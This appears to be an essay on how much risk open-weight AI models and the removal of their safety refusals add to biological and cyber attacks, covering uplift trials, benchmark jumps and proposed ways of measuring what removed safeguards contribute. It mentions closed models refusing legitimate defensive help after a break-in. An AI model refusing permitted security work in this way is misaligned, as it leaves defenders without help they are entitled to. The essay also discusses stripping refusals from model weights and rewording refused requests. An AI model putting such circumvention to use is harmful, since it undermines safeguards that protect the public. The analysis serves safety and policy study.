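The trial also did not measure the effect of removing refusals. The providers' safety classifiers were off, so participants did not face the filters that a member of the public might. But the trial compared having AI with not having it, rather than a model that refuses with one that does not. The tasks were also harmless, so they may have triggered few refusals.

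Removing safeguards could add more risk in biology than in hacking, because some models, such as Muse Glimmer, decline most dangerous biology requests. But unlocking an answer adds little risk if the person cannot use it. For a novice, the added risk depends mainly on how much practical help current models give, and the 2025 trial isn't enough to determine that.

Biological attacks also take longer to defend against than computer intrusions. A software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A small increase in the chance of a successful biological attack could therefore matter more than a similar increase in the chance of an intrusion.

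### When similar models already exist

Developers can defend an open release by arguing that people can already download a model almost as capable. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison when it released gpt-oss. The argument is often sound for a single release, since withholding one model prevents little harm if an attacker can use another.

But small steps can add up. Suppose a novice using the best available open model has a 5% chance of completing a certain attack, and every developer agrees not to publish a model that raises that chance by more than 3 percentage points over the best one already available. After ten releases that follow this rule, the chance could reach 35%, seven times what it was.

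The rule fails because the baseline moves with each release. If the developers had instead agreed to stay within 10 points of the original 5%, the fourth release would have broken the limit by raising the chance to 17%. But a fixed baseline would require the fourth developer to hold back even though the third developer's model, at 14%, was already public and nobody could recall it. Holding back would prevent only 3 points of added risk, and only until a less careful rival published something similar. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show that developers need to coordinate but cannot make them coordinate.

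Open models' hacking ability also rose in steps in summer 2026, though not all the steps were small. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Kimi K3 then scored 32%, and GLM-5.3 later scored 61.1%. The weights of GLM-5.3 were due about ten weeks after those of GLM-5.2. CAISI counted the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3, so if it scored the earlier models differently, that may explain some of the last increase.

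Z.ai's own figures show a similar rise, from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. KrASIA reports that the company kept the same base model and achieved this through further training, which Z.ai says was not specifically for cybersecurity. Z.ai also said the new model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. A group with enough computing power could in principle give an already published model similar training, so the risk the model adds could grow after its release.

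Models described as "similar" can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker. Two models may get the same test score even though one costs far less, runs on a smaller machine or refuses less often. A release can also add harm by giving attackers a capability sooner. If they get it four months early and use it for 20 extra attacks a month, the release adds 80 attacks, even though a rival would eventually have published an equally capable model.

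### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, so the added attacks alone don't measure the net harm. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both access to similar abilities, which only a few well-resourced organisations would otherwise have. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but it also experienced the problem directly when closed models refused to help it after the July 2026 break-in. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* draws the same lesson from that incident, and points out that the users who set off the attack were running a closed model.

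People who look for flaws to fix them are also getting better at working with open models, according to Lawfare. They have some advantages over attackers. A company can examine its own source code and watch its own systems for signs of intrusion.

The gains are uneven across organisations. A large company can run a model over its code and install fixes quickly, while a small clinic may depend on a supplier and go months without an update. AISI describes the four-to-seven-month gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, but it helps only those who use it. An attacker needs to find only one organisation that has not prepared, and a model that does the searching makes this easier.

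Most of these benefits come from the model's ability and from an organisation being able to run it privately. Removing refusals adds to them only where the original model would have declined legitimate work. If a model seldom refuses security work, neither defenders nor attackers gain much from removing its refusals.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer a way to weigh these benefits against the risks, or to measure what society loses when a developer withholds a model. So even a precise estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to release one.

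### Separating removal from capability

A trial with three groups could directly measure the effect of removing safeguards. One group would have only the internet, another would have an open-weight model as released, and the third would have the same model with its refusals removed. Suppose 10% of the first group completed a task, 18% of the second and 20% of the third. The model as released would have added 8 percentage points to the completion rate, and removing its refusals would have added another 2.

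The tasks would have to be safe stand-ins that the original model nevertheless treated as dangerous, because otherwise removing its safeguards would make no difference. Participants would also need permission to rephrase refused requests, as real users can. Because the effect of removal may be much smaller than the effect of the model itself, the trial would need far more people than the 153 Hong and colleagues recruited.

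Police and security companies could collect similar evidence from real attacks. When they recover an attacker's computer, they could record which model was on it, whether someone had altered the weights and whether any provider could have seen the requests. They could then send the same requests to the original model in a closed test environment. If it answered nearly all of them, removing the safeguards probably made little difference to that attack. If it refused the crucial ones even after several rewordings, removing them may have been essential.

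A host that sells both original and modified versions of a model could also provide evidence by comparing the abuse it detects on each. A higher rate of abuse on the modified version would not prove that the missing refusals caused it, because people with harmful aims may prefer that version. But if the same customers tried the original first and switched after a refusal, the host could use its records to measure how often refusals had blocked them.

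Comparing crime before and after a modified copy appears is unlikely to show how much harm removing the safeguards added. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the original, so any increase in crime that followed could have come from either.
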